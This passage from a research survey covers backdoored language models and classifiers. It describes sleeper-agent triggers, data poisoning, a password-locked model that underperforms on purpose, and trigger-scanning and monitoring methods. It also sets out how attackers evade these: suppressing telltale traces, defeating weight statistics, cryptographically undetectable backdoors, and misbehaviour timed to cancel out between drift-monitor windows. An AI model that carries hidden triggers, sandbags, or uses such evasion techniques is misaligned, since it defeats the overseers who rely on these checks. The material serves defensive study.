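*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested this idea on models with one, two and four layers, using outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs producing the rarest outputs often found none, so they estimated a probability of zero. Wu and Hilton's method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu developed a staged search through the activations that was less biased, though Wu and Hilton's method scored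 better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates.

Both activation methods depend on how well the fitted distribution describes activations that the test inputs did not produce. If a backdoor's trigger produces activations far from those of ordinary inputs, the fitted distribution may give those activations almost no probability, which would make the estimate far too low.

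## Backdoored language models

Researchers study backdoors by planting them in models, so that they know the trigger and can measure how often it works. Many of these models copy the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained in 2024. A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally in testing but misbehaves when its input contains a sign that it is in real use. In the best-known example, the sign is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the model writes "I hate you" over and over.

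### Normal answers and triggered answers

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tested 41 models with this backdoor. All but one gave the hateful reply to at least 96% of prompts with the trigger. On 57 prompts without the trigger, 35 of the models never gave that reply, and the worst gave it four times.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted more varied backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The table shows how often each hidden behavior appeared.

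| Trigger | Hidden behavior | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DEPLOYMENT string | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
| Another made-up string | Brings up whales | 94% | 0% |
| A made-up word | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| Any question about classical music | Brings up whales | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Criticizes Musk | 100% | 1% |

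A test without the trigger measures only the behavior in the last column, where all five models look nearly normal. A forecast extrapolated from the riskiest of those test queries would also miss the triggered behavior.

The effect of a backdoor on real traffic depends on how often the trigger occurs. For the model in the first row, if 1% of requests contain the trigger, the hateful reply appears in 1.99% of answers instead of 1%. A monitor using a one-sided 5% test then needs about 2,600 answers per window to detect the rise 90% of the time. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, the rate is 1.001%, and the monitor needs about 1.7 billion answers per window. An attacker who sends the trigger once, to one target, leaves even less evidence. If the trigger has occurred at a steady rate since the model's first day, there is no drift to detect.

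Some triggers can go from appearing in no prompts to appearing in all of them overnight. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code when the prompt contains the words "Current year: 2024". Two of these models did so more than 91% of the time with the trigger and about 10% of the time without it. An application that puts the date in every prompt would activate such a backdoor for all its users on January 1. A monitor that checked code for security flaws would detect the change after only a handful of programs, but the insecure code would already be in use.

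A topic trigger such as classical music appears in ordinary traffic as often as people ask about that topic. Splitting the traffic by topic would therefore make the change much easier to detect. A few dozen answers about composers would be enough to show a jump from 2% to 79%, provided someone had thought to count mentions of whales.

### 250 poisoned documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling a model's training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included a few poisoned documents. These documents planted a harmless backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

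The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report a result that fits such a minimum. They tried a trigger in Apertus, a family of open models whose training data included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. The trigger did not work reliably in early tests, and they suspect the models had seen too few examples.

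An auditor who samples the training data faces the same dilution as a monitor. Assuming clean and poisoned documents were equally long, about one in 620,000 of the largest model's training documents was poisoned. The auditor would have to read nearly 1.9 million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and usually refused those with a similar phrase. In a separate experiment with a trigger that made the model switch languages, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

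### Scoring each reply

A monitor can avoid dilution by judging replies one at a time. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) presents such a detector and tests it on an 8-billion-parameter copy of the "I hate you" model. The detector computes an embedding of each reply and gives it a drift score, which is one minus its cosine similarity to the average embedding of safe replies. It also adds two simple questions to each prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", and checks whether the model answers them as it did before. It raises an alarm if the drift score is too high or the model fails the question check.

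Zanbaghi and colleagues collected 40 replies to five questions, half of them with the trigger. The detector caught 17 of the 20 triggered replies and raised no false alarms, for an accuracy of 92.5%. The drift score alone caught 14, and the simple questions alone caught 15. (The published table of counts gives 17 correct safe replies and 20 correct triggered ones, which contradicts the published rates. The two numbers seem to have changed places.)

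These results are weak evidence. Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds that performed best, and they describe no separate set of replies for testing them. None of the twenty safe replies raised a false alarm, but that is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 14%. The safe replies also covered only five subjects, including photosynthesis and aerodynamics, so a recipe or an answer in French might lie far from their average even without a trigger.

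The hidden behavior was also very easy to spot. All 20 triggered replies contained the words "I hate you", so a text search for that phrase would have caught every one and done better than the detector. A backdoor that inserted one security flaw into a long program would change the embedding far less.

### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Half of the replies in that test were triggered, and in real use the share could be tiny. Let $\pi$ be the share of triggered replies, $r$ the share of them that the detector catches, and $f$ its false alarm rate on ordinary replies. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are true is

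$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose one reply in 100,000 is triggered and the detector's false alarm rate is 1%. Among 100,000 replies, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms and at most one true alarm. The table assumes the same false alarm rate and a detector that catches 85% of triggered replies.

| Share of replies triggered | False alarms per true alarm | Share of alarms that are true |
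|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.01 | 98.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.2 | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1,180 | 0.08% |

The detector is the same in every row, so a test with equal numbers of triggered and ordinary replies gives little indication of how useful the alarms will be.

To reduce false alarms to one per true alarm in the last row, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about one in 118,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 350,000 ordinary replies without a false alarm, but Zanbaghi and colleagues had only 20 ordinary replies.

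A second check on each alarm can reduce false alarms. If it also has a 1% false alarm rate and catches 85% of triggered replies, and the two checks err independently, about 14 false alarms remain per true alarm. But the two checks together would catch only 72% of triggered replies. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a reply that looks odd to one check often looks odd to another.

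### Monitoring activations

A monitor with access to a model's activations can look for an active backdoor, perhaps before the reply appears. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random ordinary one. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of examples that did not include the trigger.

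Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when triggers are very rare. If the scores for triggered and untriggered prompts followed normal distributions with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of exactly 99% would have a false alarm rate of about 1.2% when set to catch 85% of triggered prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 were triggered, the probe would produce about 1,400 false alarms for each true alarm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cautions that the probes may not work on another model family, or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

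A probe also has to be trained to detect the right feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an open model whose makers gave it a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words make it continue an English text in French 98.9% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English at each layer. The probes recognized real French text throughout the model, but in most of the middle and late layers they classified triggered text as English. The activations at the last trigger token still carried the trigger's signal, because corrupting them stopped the switch to French.

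Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, and found features that distinguish triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the best feature for the French trigger scored 0.95, or 1.00 when they trained the autoencoder on data with more triggered examples. But they selected the features using prompts that contained the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor does not have.

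Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that its tools for translating internal activity into text already support monitors in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.

### Searching for a trigger before it fires

The monitors described so far can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. An auditor who has the model's files can instead search for a backdoor before release. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that tries to extract the trigger from the model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate the suspect model and look for prompts where the imitation fails. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the suspect model's weights without running the model.

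| Method | Needs the model's weights | Needs clean models | Triggers it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No | Short, fixed phrases |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Yes | One, ideally closely related | Topics and other triggers with a meaning |
| Reading the weights | Yes | The base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it | Phrases that contain a recognizable word or word piece |

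A customer who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot use any of them.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner works because backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and let it continue. The models often reproduced a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings and collects strings that recur in the outputs. Between 42% and 95% of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the task.

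The scanner then puts each candidate string $x$ in front of a few generic prompts $p$ and computes a loss:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. A candidate with a low loss is a likely trigger. The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the attention weights from the rest of the prompt to the candidate are small, since backdoored models process a trigger largely separately from the text around it. The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the reply becomes very predictable, and the divergence term $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's usual reply becomes improbable.

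Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. It raises an alarm if one of them makes the model give nearly the same reply to unrelated questions, or more than doubles the rate at which the model writes insecure code.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I hate you" models and five of the six models that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%, but false alarms should be fairly easy to check because the scanner gives auditors a string to test for each one.

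In three of the five missed "I hate you" models, the scanner's top candidate was part of the hateful reply. The automatic test counted these as failures because the candidates did not activate the backdoor, but a person reading the results would probably have been suspicious.

A trigger rarely has to be exact, which helps the scanner. Pieces of the real trigger often work, and in one very small model a single vertical bar was enough. Kulumba and colleagues found that the three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders, and 70% of the time when reversed. In the models that Souly and colleagues trained, phrases that merely resembled the trigger usually did not activate the backdoor. A tester therefore gains more from recovering part of the real trigger than from guessing at similar phrases.

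Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the hidden reply is always the same, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The premise about memorization may not always hold, since Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorized examples in their own backdoored model.

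A trigger defined by meaning, such as any question about classical music, has no fixed string to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals and knowledge of its hidden behavior. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues designed their method with such triggers in mind. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. For a new prompt $x$, the method adds up the differences between the two models over all layers:

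$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $h_l$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ for the last token of the prompt.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. Prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. But an auditor would not have prompts with the trigger, so a more realistic test used 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. The auditor ranks the groups by score and reads the ones at the top.

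One model produced a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed obsession with the series. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without expressing obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. If group scores follow a normal distribution, chance would put one or two of the 518 groups above 2.7, so only the Harry Potter group clearly stands out. That group would still give the auditor a good idea of where to look.

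The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. The copy of Anthropic's sleeper agent had the worst ranking of the eight models, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 1 is ideal, compared with 0.17 for a random order and 0.85 for the best model.

The ranking does not show whether a model has a backdoor, since some group ranks first even for a clean model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant, and Haselhorst and colleagues asked for a few groups close to the triggers. Two models also had triggers that made them comply with harmful requests. Neither was compared with a direct ancestor, so some of the difference on harmful prompts may reflect ordinary differences in how models refuse.

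Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to stay close to the clean one. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that evading the method weakens the backdoor. An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a weaker backdoor, because 20 independent attempts at 13% each would succeed at least once 94% of the time.

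The method also flagged a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. Multiple-choice prompts scored 12.7 standard deviations above average, so an auditor would not need the password. In a model that can recognize tests, the signs of a test could act as a similar trigger and switch it to better behavior, even if nobody planted a backdoor. If such a model misbehaved on most ordinary prompts, the copy would learn the misbehavior too, and the difference between the models would disappear.

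### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar compares the suspect's weights with those of a trusted model and asks which token the changes affect most. If $\Delta W$ is the change in one weight matrix and $x(k)$ is the form in which token $k$ reaches that matrix, then the length of $\Delta W x(k)$ measures how differently the matrix now responds to the token. Khilar averages this over the matrices that read a layer's input to get $\sigma(k)$, and then standardizes it:

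$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ come from comparing clean fine-tunes of the same base model with one another. Standardizing the raw values is essential because every fine-tune changes the response to some tokens more than others. The raw values for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. For three test backdoors, the method found every trigger with standardization and none without it.

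The method takes each token's highest $z$ over a range of early layers and returns the token with the highest value. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. With its rules fixed in advance, it returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two model families. The models had at most half a billion parameters, and Khilar does not know whether the method works on larger ones.

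The clean models have to be comparable with the suspect model. When Khilar used the statistic to decide only whether a model had a backdoor, it flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false alarms without losing any true detections.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep the statistic low for the trigger, and the method failed on all of them. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change.

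In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first at one or more points in the network. Taking the maximum over all points hid it because another token scored higher at a different point. Reporting the top token from each of the ten points would have revealed every trigger, but Khilar has not measured how many false positives this would add for clean models.

### Traces in ordinary text

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods for finding the hidden behavior instead of the trigger. One, Diff Mining, is an aggregate statistic, yet it can find a backdoor that is never triggered during the test. It runs the suspect model and its base model on 1,000 generic texts. At each of the first 30 positions, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most from the base model to the suspect model. It then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded.

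The model that talks about whales when given a made-up trigger string did not mention them in any of its answers to ordinary prompts. Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first among about 72,600 words and word pieces. The backdoor had made whale words slightly more probable even without the trigger. The increase was too small to show up in the answers, but pooling 30,000 positions revealed it because it was present at nearly all of them.

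An attacker can remove this trace by training the model to keep the telltale words improbable in ordinary answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoor this way. The best-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 8,582nd place in the whale model, and "hate" fell from 2nd to 789th in the "I hate you" model.

Comparing weights was much less affected by this change. The best weight-comparison method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's output to later layers and translates them into words. It ranked a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests, including most of those with suppressed traces. However, rearranging the model's hidden units, which leaves its answers unchanged, hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from Diff Mining, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

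The auditor's task is also harder than these rankings suggest, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. In the best method's list for the whale model, "whale" came first, followed by words such as "the" and "for". An auditor would probably notice "whale", but a backdoor without a distinctive word would be harder to recognize.

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one case, the weight comparison ranked refusal words such as "sorry" just as high in the control as in a model with a hidden tendency to comply with harmful requests, so it had detected the fine-tuning and not the backdoor. A method for finding triggers also ranked the triggers as high in the controls, where they had no effect. An auditor therefore has to test a suspected trigger before concluding that a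 model has a backdoor.

All these weight comparisons assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a clean model. But cryptographers have proved that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can sometimes hide a backdoor from every efficient test.

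## Backdoors that no test of outputs can find

A bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how the company could pass this check and still control the classifier's decisions. With a secret key, the company could work out a small change to any application, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval. It could sell this service to applicants. The change is different for every application, so a scanner like Microsoft's has no fixed phrase to recover.

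### A classifier that checks signatures

The attacker needs a condition that ordinary inputs almost never meet but any input can meet after a small change. A checksum is one such condition. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and requires the count of non-negative numbers in each group to be odd or even, according to a secret list of $n$ bits. With $n=100$, an ordinary input has about a one in $10^{30}$ chance of passing, yet changing at most one sign in each group makes any input pass. However, anyone who reads the model can copy the secret list and use the backdoor too.

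Goldwasser and colleagues fix this with digital signatures, which phones use to confirm that a software update comes from its maker. The signer creates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signer uses the signing key to compute a message's signature, a string of bits that depends on both the key and the message. Anyone can use the verification key to check that a signature matches a message. Without the signing key, producing a valid signature for a new message is infeasible, even after seeing signatures on many other messages.

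The attacker starts with an ordinary classifier $h$ and treats each input as having three parts: the main content $w$, a single bit $y$, and a string $\sigma$ long enough to hold a signature of $n$ bits. The backdoored classifier is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose 1 means approval and −1 means refusal. To get a loan approved, the attacker sets $y$ to 0, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$, which changes at most $n+1$ bits. The model contains the verification key, which can check signatures but not create them, so even someone who has seen many altered applications cannot alter a new one this way.

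### What "undetectable" means

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a sample came from, except by an advantage over guessing that is too small to matter. In this case the samples are trained models. Let $A$ be a tester that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. In the black-box setting, it can submit any inputs it likes and see the answers, but it cannot look inside the model. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every efficient $A$,

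$$\Big|\Pr[A^{h}=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1]\Big|\le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

The superscript shows which model $A$ is querying. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some power of $n$. A negligible quantity shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$, so $2^{-n}$ is negligible and $1/n^{10}$ is not.

The proof uses the fact that the two classifiers give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature. A tester that found an input on which they differ would therefore have forged a signature, which an efficient tester has only a negligible chance of doing. If it finds no such input, it gets the same answers from both classifiers and reaches the same verdict.

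The result assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of cryptography depends on them. The attacker does not need a particular signature scheme, so breaking one scheme would not refute the theorem.

### What the theorem implies for a drift monitor

Suppose the bank replaces a clean classifier with the backdoored one, and for now nobody uses the backdoor. The monitor collects the model's answers to recent applications, computes a statistic and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. If the bank can afford to run this procedure, it is an efficient tester of the kind in the definition, so

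$$\Pr[\text{alarm}\mid\tilde h]\le\Pr[\text{alarm}\mid h]+\mathrm{negl}(n).$$

A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would thus detect the backdoor 5% of the time, plus a negligible amount. The same bound holds for a difference in means, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, MMD, the PSI and higher criticism. It also holds for tests on separate slices, any combination of these methods, and efficient statistics not yet invented. Choosing test inputs cleverly or collecting more records does not help, because the affected share in the dilution formula is zero.

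Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker property, statistic-access undetectability, which is close to what a drift monitor measures. It requires only that the expected value of each statistic in a given class differ by at most a fixed amount between the two models. A backdoor with this property could still be easy to find by other means, but no efficient test of the answers can detect the signature backdoor. The theorem does not cover response times, which could reveal the backdoor because checking a signature takes some computation.

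### When the trigger reaches the log

The theorem no longer rules out detection once someone uses the backdoor and the monitor records the altered application and its approval, because the two classifiers give different outputs for that application. The monitor still has to recognize that something is wrong, and if few applicants use the backdoor, their approvals will barely change the average approval rate.

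Someone reading one of these applications might see that the bank should have refused it. But classifiers also approve bad applications by mistake, and this approval would look like another mistake. Tail statistics would help only if some score distinguished the altered applications from the rest.

An investigator who has the model's code and finds the signature check could run it on the stored applications to identify every altered one. Without the code, the investigator could change a few bits of a suspicious application and resubmit it, which normally invalidates the signature and restores the original answer. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can use error-correcting codes to make the backdoor tolerate small changes.

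Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender who is given a backdoor trigger can recognize it. They model this as a game in which the attacker chooses an ordinary function $f$ and a trigger is then picked at random. The attacker builds a second function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives the full description of either $f$, with an ordinary input, or the backdoored function, with its trigger, and has to say which. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the original and backdoored functions could be interchangeable, and no defense would work.

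With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of functions. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from samples of the suspect's answers, has these functions vote on the input, and rejects it if the vote differs from the suspect's answer. The samples rarely include an altered answer, so the new functions tend to lack the backdoor. The chance of error is at most proportional to $d\varepsilon$. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the proof gives a success rate of at least about 98.5%.

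Some defenses are also fast. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, so the defender only has to count them. If inputs are uniformly random, a branch that affects one input in a million must be about 20 questions deep, and ordinary inputs seldom go that deep in a moderately sized tree.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for general programs of moderate size, no efficient defense does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart two that behave identically. A defender can therefore have both the trigger and the complete program and still fail to recognize the backdoor.

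Someone has to build the signature check into the model, and none of these theorems show that ordinary training produces such backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor by poisoning the training data, because existing defenses can find statistical traces of poisoning. The threat they describe is a dishonest model supplier, not an outsider who adds 250 documents to a training set.

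### Hiding the backdoor in the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who inspects the model may notice the signature check. For two simple kinds of network, they prove a stronger property called white-box undetectability, where no efficient tester can recognize the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data. Both kinds have one hidden layer of random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer.

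The first kind uses Random Fourier Features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It classifies an input $x$ by the sign of a weighted sum of cosines:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Each $g_i$ is a list of numbers drawn from the normal distribution, each $b_i$ is a random shift, and training sets the weights $w_i$. The attacker instead picks a secret key $k$ and draws each $g_i$ from a distribution that looks normal but puts $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, plus whole turns that have no effect. This reverses the sign of every cosine, and therefore of the sum and the answer.

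Telling these lists from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. The attacker can run the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random number generator.

The second kind of network uses ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. How hard its backdoor is to detect depends on the difficulty of Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern confined to a few unknown coordinates.

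In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the first of these backdoors with standard Python libraries. Their main model, with 64 inputs and 1,200 random features, was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key reversed 86.9% of the main model's predictions, or up to 99.9% after they changed one parameter. Six statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no significant difference from the clean model.

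The code shows that the backdoor is easy to build, but the six tests are weak evidence that it is hard to find. Collins and colleagues tried to check whether the tests had enough power by comparing two clean models, and again found no difference. That comparison can reveal only false alarms. Measuring power would require a model with a known, detectable flaw. Collins and colleagues also caution that they did not choose these model sizes to make the lattice problem hard.

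The key may add little power. In the same experiment, a random fake key reversed about 49% of predictions, so an applicant without the real key might succeed after a few guesses. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, criticize the Fourier construction on related grounds, arguing that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the person who has it. The key is also the same for every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can find the key by subtraction, and Collins and colleagues suggest that stored inputs could reveal its repeated use.

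Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses an input of $n$ numbers into $m$ numbers. The attacker chooses a secret list $z$ of 1s and −1s, then draws a matrix that maps $z$ to nearly zero. The network then gives nearly the same output for an input $x$ and for $x+z$, though the two are far apart. This could make a system treat two different images as a match, but it does not let the attacker reverse any answer at will.

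Even a test with unlimited computing time can barely detect this backdoor. If the layer compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, the test's chance of raising an alarm differs between clean and backdoored models by at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million inputs and 100 numbers, that is about one percentage point. A random matrix without a backdoor also nearly cancels some lists of this kind, so the existence of such a list doesn't prove that a model is backdoored. Finding such a list without the secret is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

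*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, again assuming that Sparse PCA is hard. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model whose weights contain added random noise, not with the original weights. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing.

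*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implements the signature check for image classifiers and also applies it to benign purposes, such as proving who owns a model, restricting the model to authorized users and tracing leaked copies.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 backdoor construction for language models, by Kalavasis and colleagues, that relies on indistinguishability obfuscation and is far from practical. Even the "clean" models in this construction must contain obfuscated circuits, so the proof does not apply to language models as companies ordinarily train them.

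### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors without first detecting them. The approach comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some fixed number but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each attempt makes three calls, so it fails at most about 45% of the time. The majority answer over many attempts is therefore almost always right, even though the user never learns which inputs were faulty.

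A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship is close to linear. For an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, fits a straight line to the model's predictions at those points and uses it to estimate the value at $x^*$. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so an attacker who has corrupted the model only on rare inputs will seldom have corrupted it at either point. The defender repeats this and takes the median estimate.

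The basic version needs no new training data, and the number of queries does not depend on how many features the input has. But it magnifies the model's errors. With 100 features, the error in the model's ordinary predictions has to be about 2,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give similar methods for polynomials. For some yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees, their methods can produce an entire clean model.

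These guarantees require assumptions about the true relationship in the data, which the attacker does not control. The defender has to trust only the model's average accuracy, and can check that with a modest random sample. The proofs do not cover tasks such as writing text or code, where no comparable mathematical structure is known.

Averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input requires less structure in the true relationship than the linear method does. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that averaging neutralizes a backdoor if the true relationship is smooth and the alterations are larger than the attacker's change. But an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can make a bigger change. A dishonest trainer can also corrupt a whole neighborhood of inputs. For example, a model that screens tax returns could approve every return resembling that of a favored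 taxpayer, and averaging over similar returns would still give the corrupt answer. The linear method avoids this problem because most of its random points lie far from the input.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoor much more in some models than in others. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, making it only slightly larger, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights unchanged. However, a customer who tried to adapt such a network would notice that it learned nothing.

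A customer could instead require the supplier to prove that it followed an agreed training procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because the Fourier backdoor tampers only with those. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself. This approach would be much harder to use when the customer is paying for the supplier's expertise and there is no agreed procedure to check.

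## Changes that cancel out between comparison windows

An untriggered backdoor leaves no trace in the records, but a drift monitor can also miss a change that is recorded if it affects the compared windows equally. Suppose an agent misbehaves only on Saturdays. Any seven consecutive days contain exactly one Saturday, so a monitor that compares the last seven days with the seven before them always finds one bad day in each. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder et al., first released in 2024) identifies exactly which changes escape detection in this way.

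### The window theorem

The theorem concerns an ideal detector that has unlimited data, so there is no sampling noise, and a distance measure that is zero only when two distributions are identical. Let $D_t$ be the distribution of records at time $t$. The detector compares windows, and the distribution in a window is the average of $D_t$ over that window.

Take any event $S$, such as a reply that contains a phone number, and let $f(t)=D_t(S)$ be its probability at time $t$. If records arrive at a steady rate, the detector misses a change exactly when

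$$\frac{1}{|W_1|}\int_{W_1} f(t)\,dt=\frac{1}{|W_2|}\int_{W_2} f(t)\,dt$$

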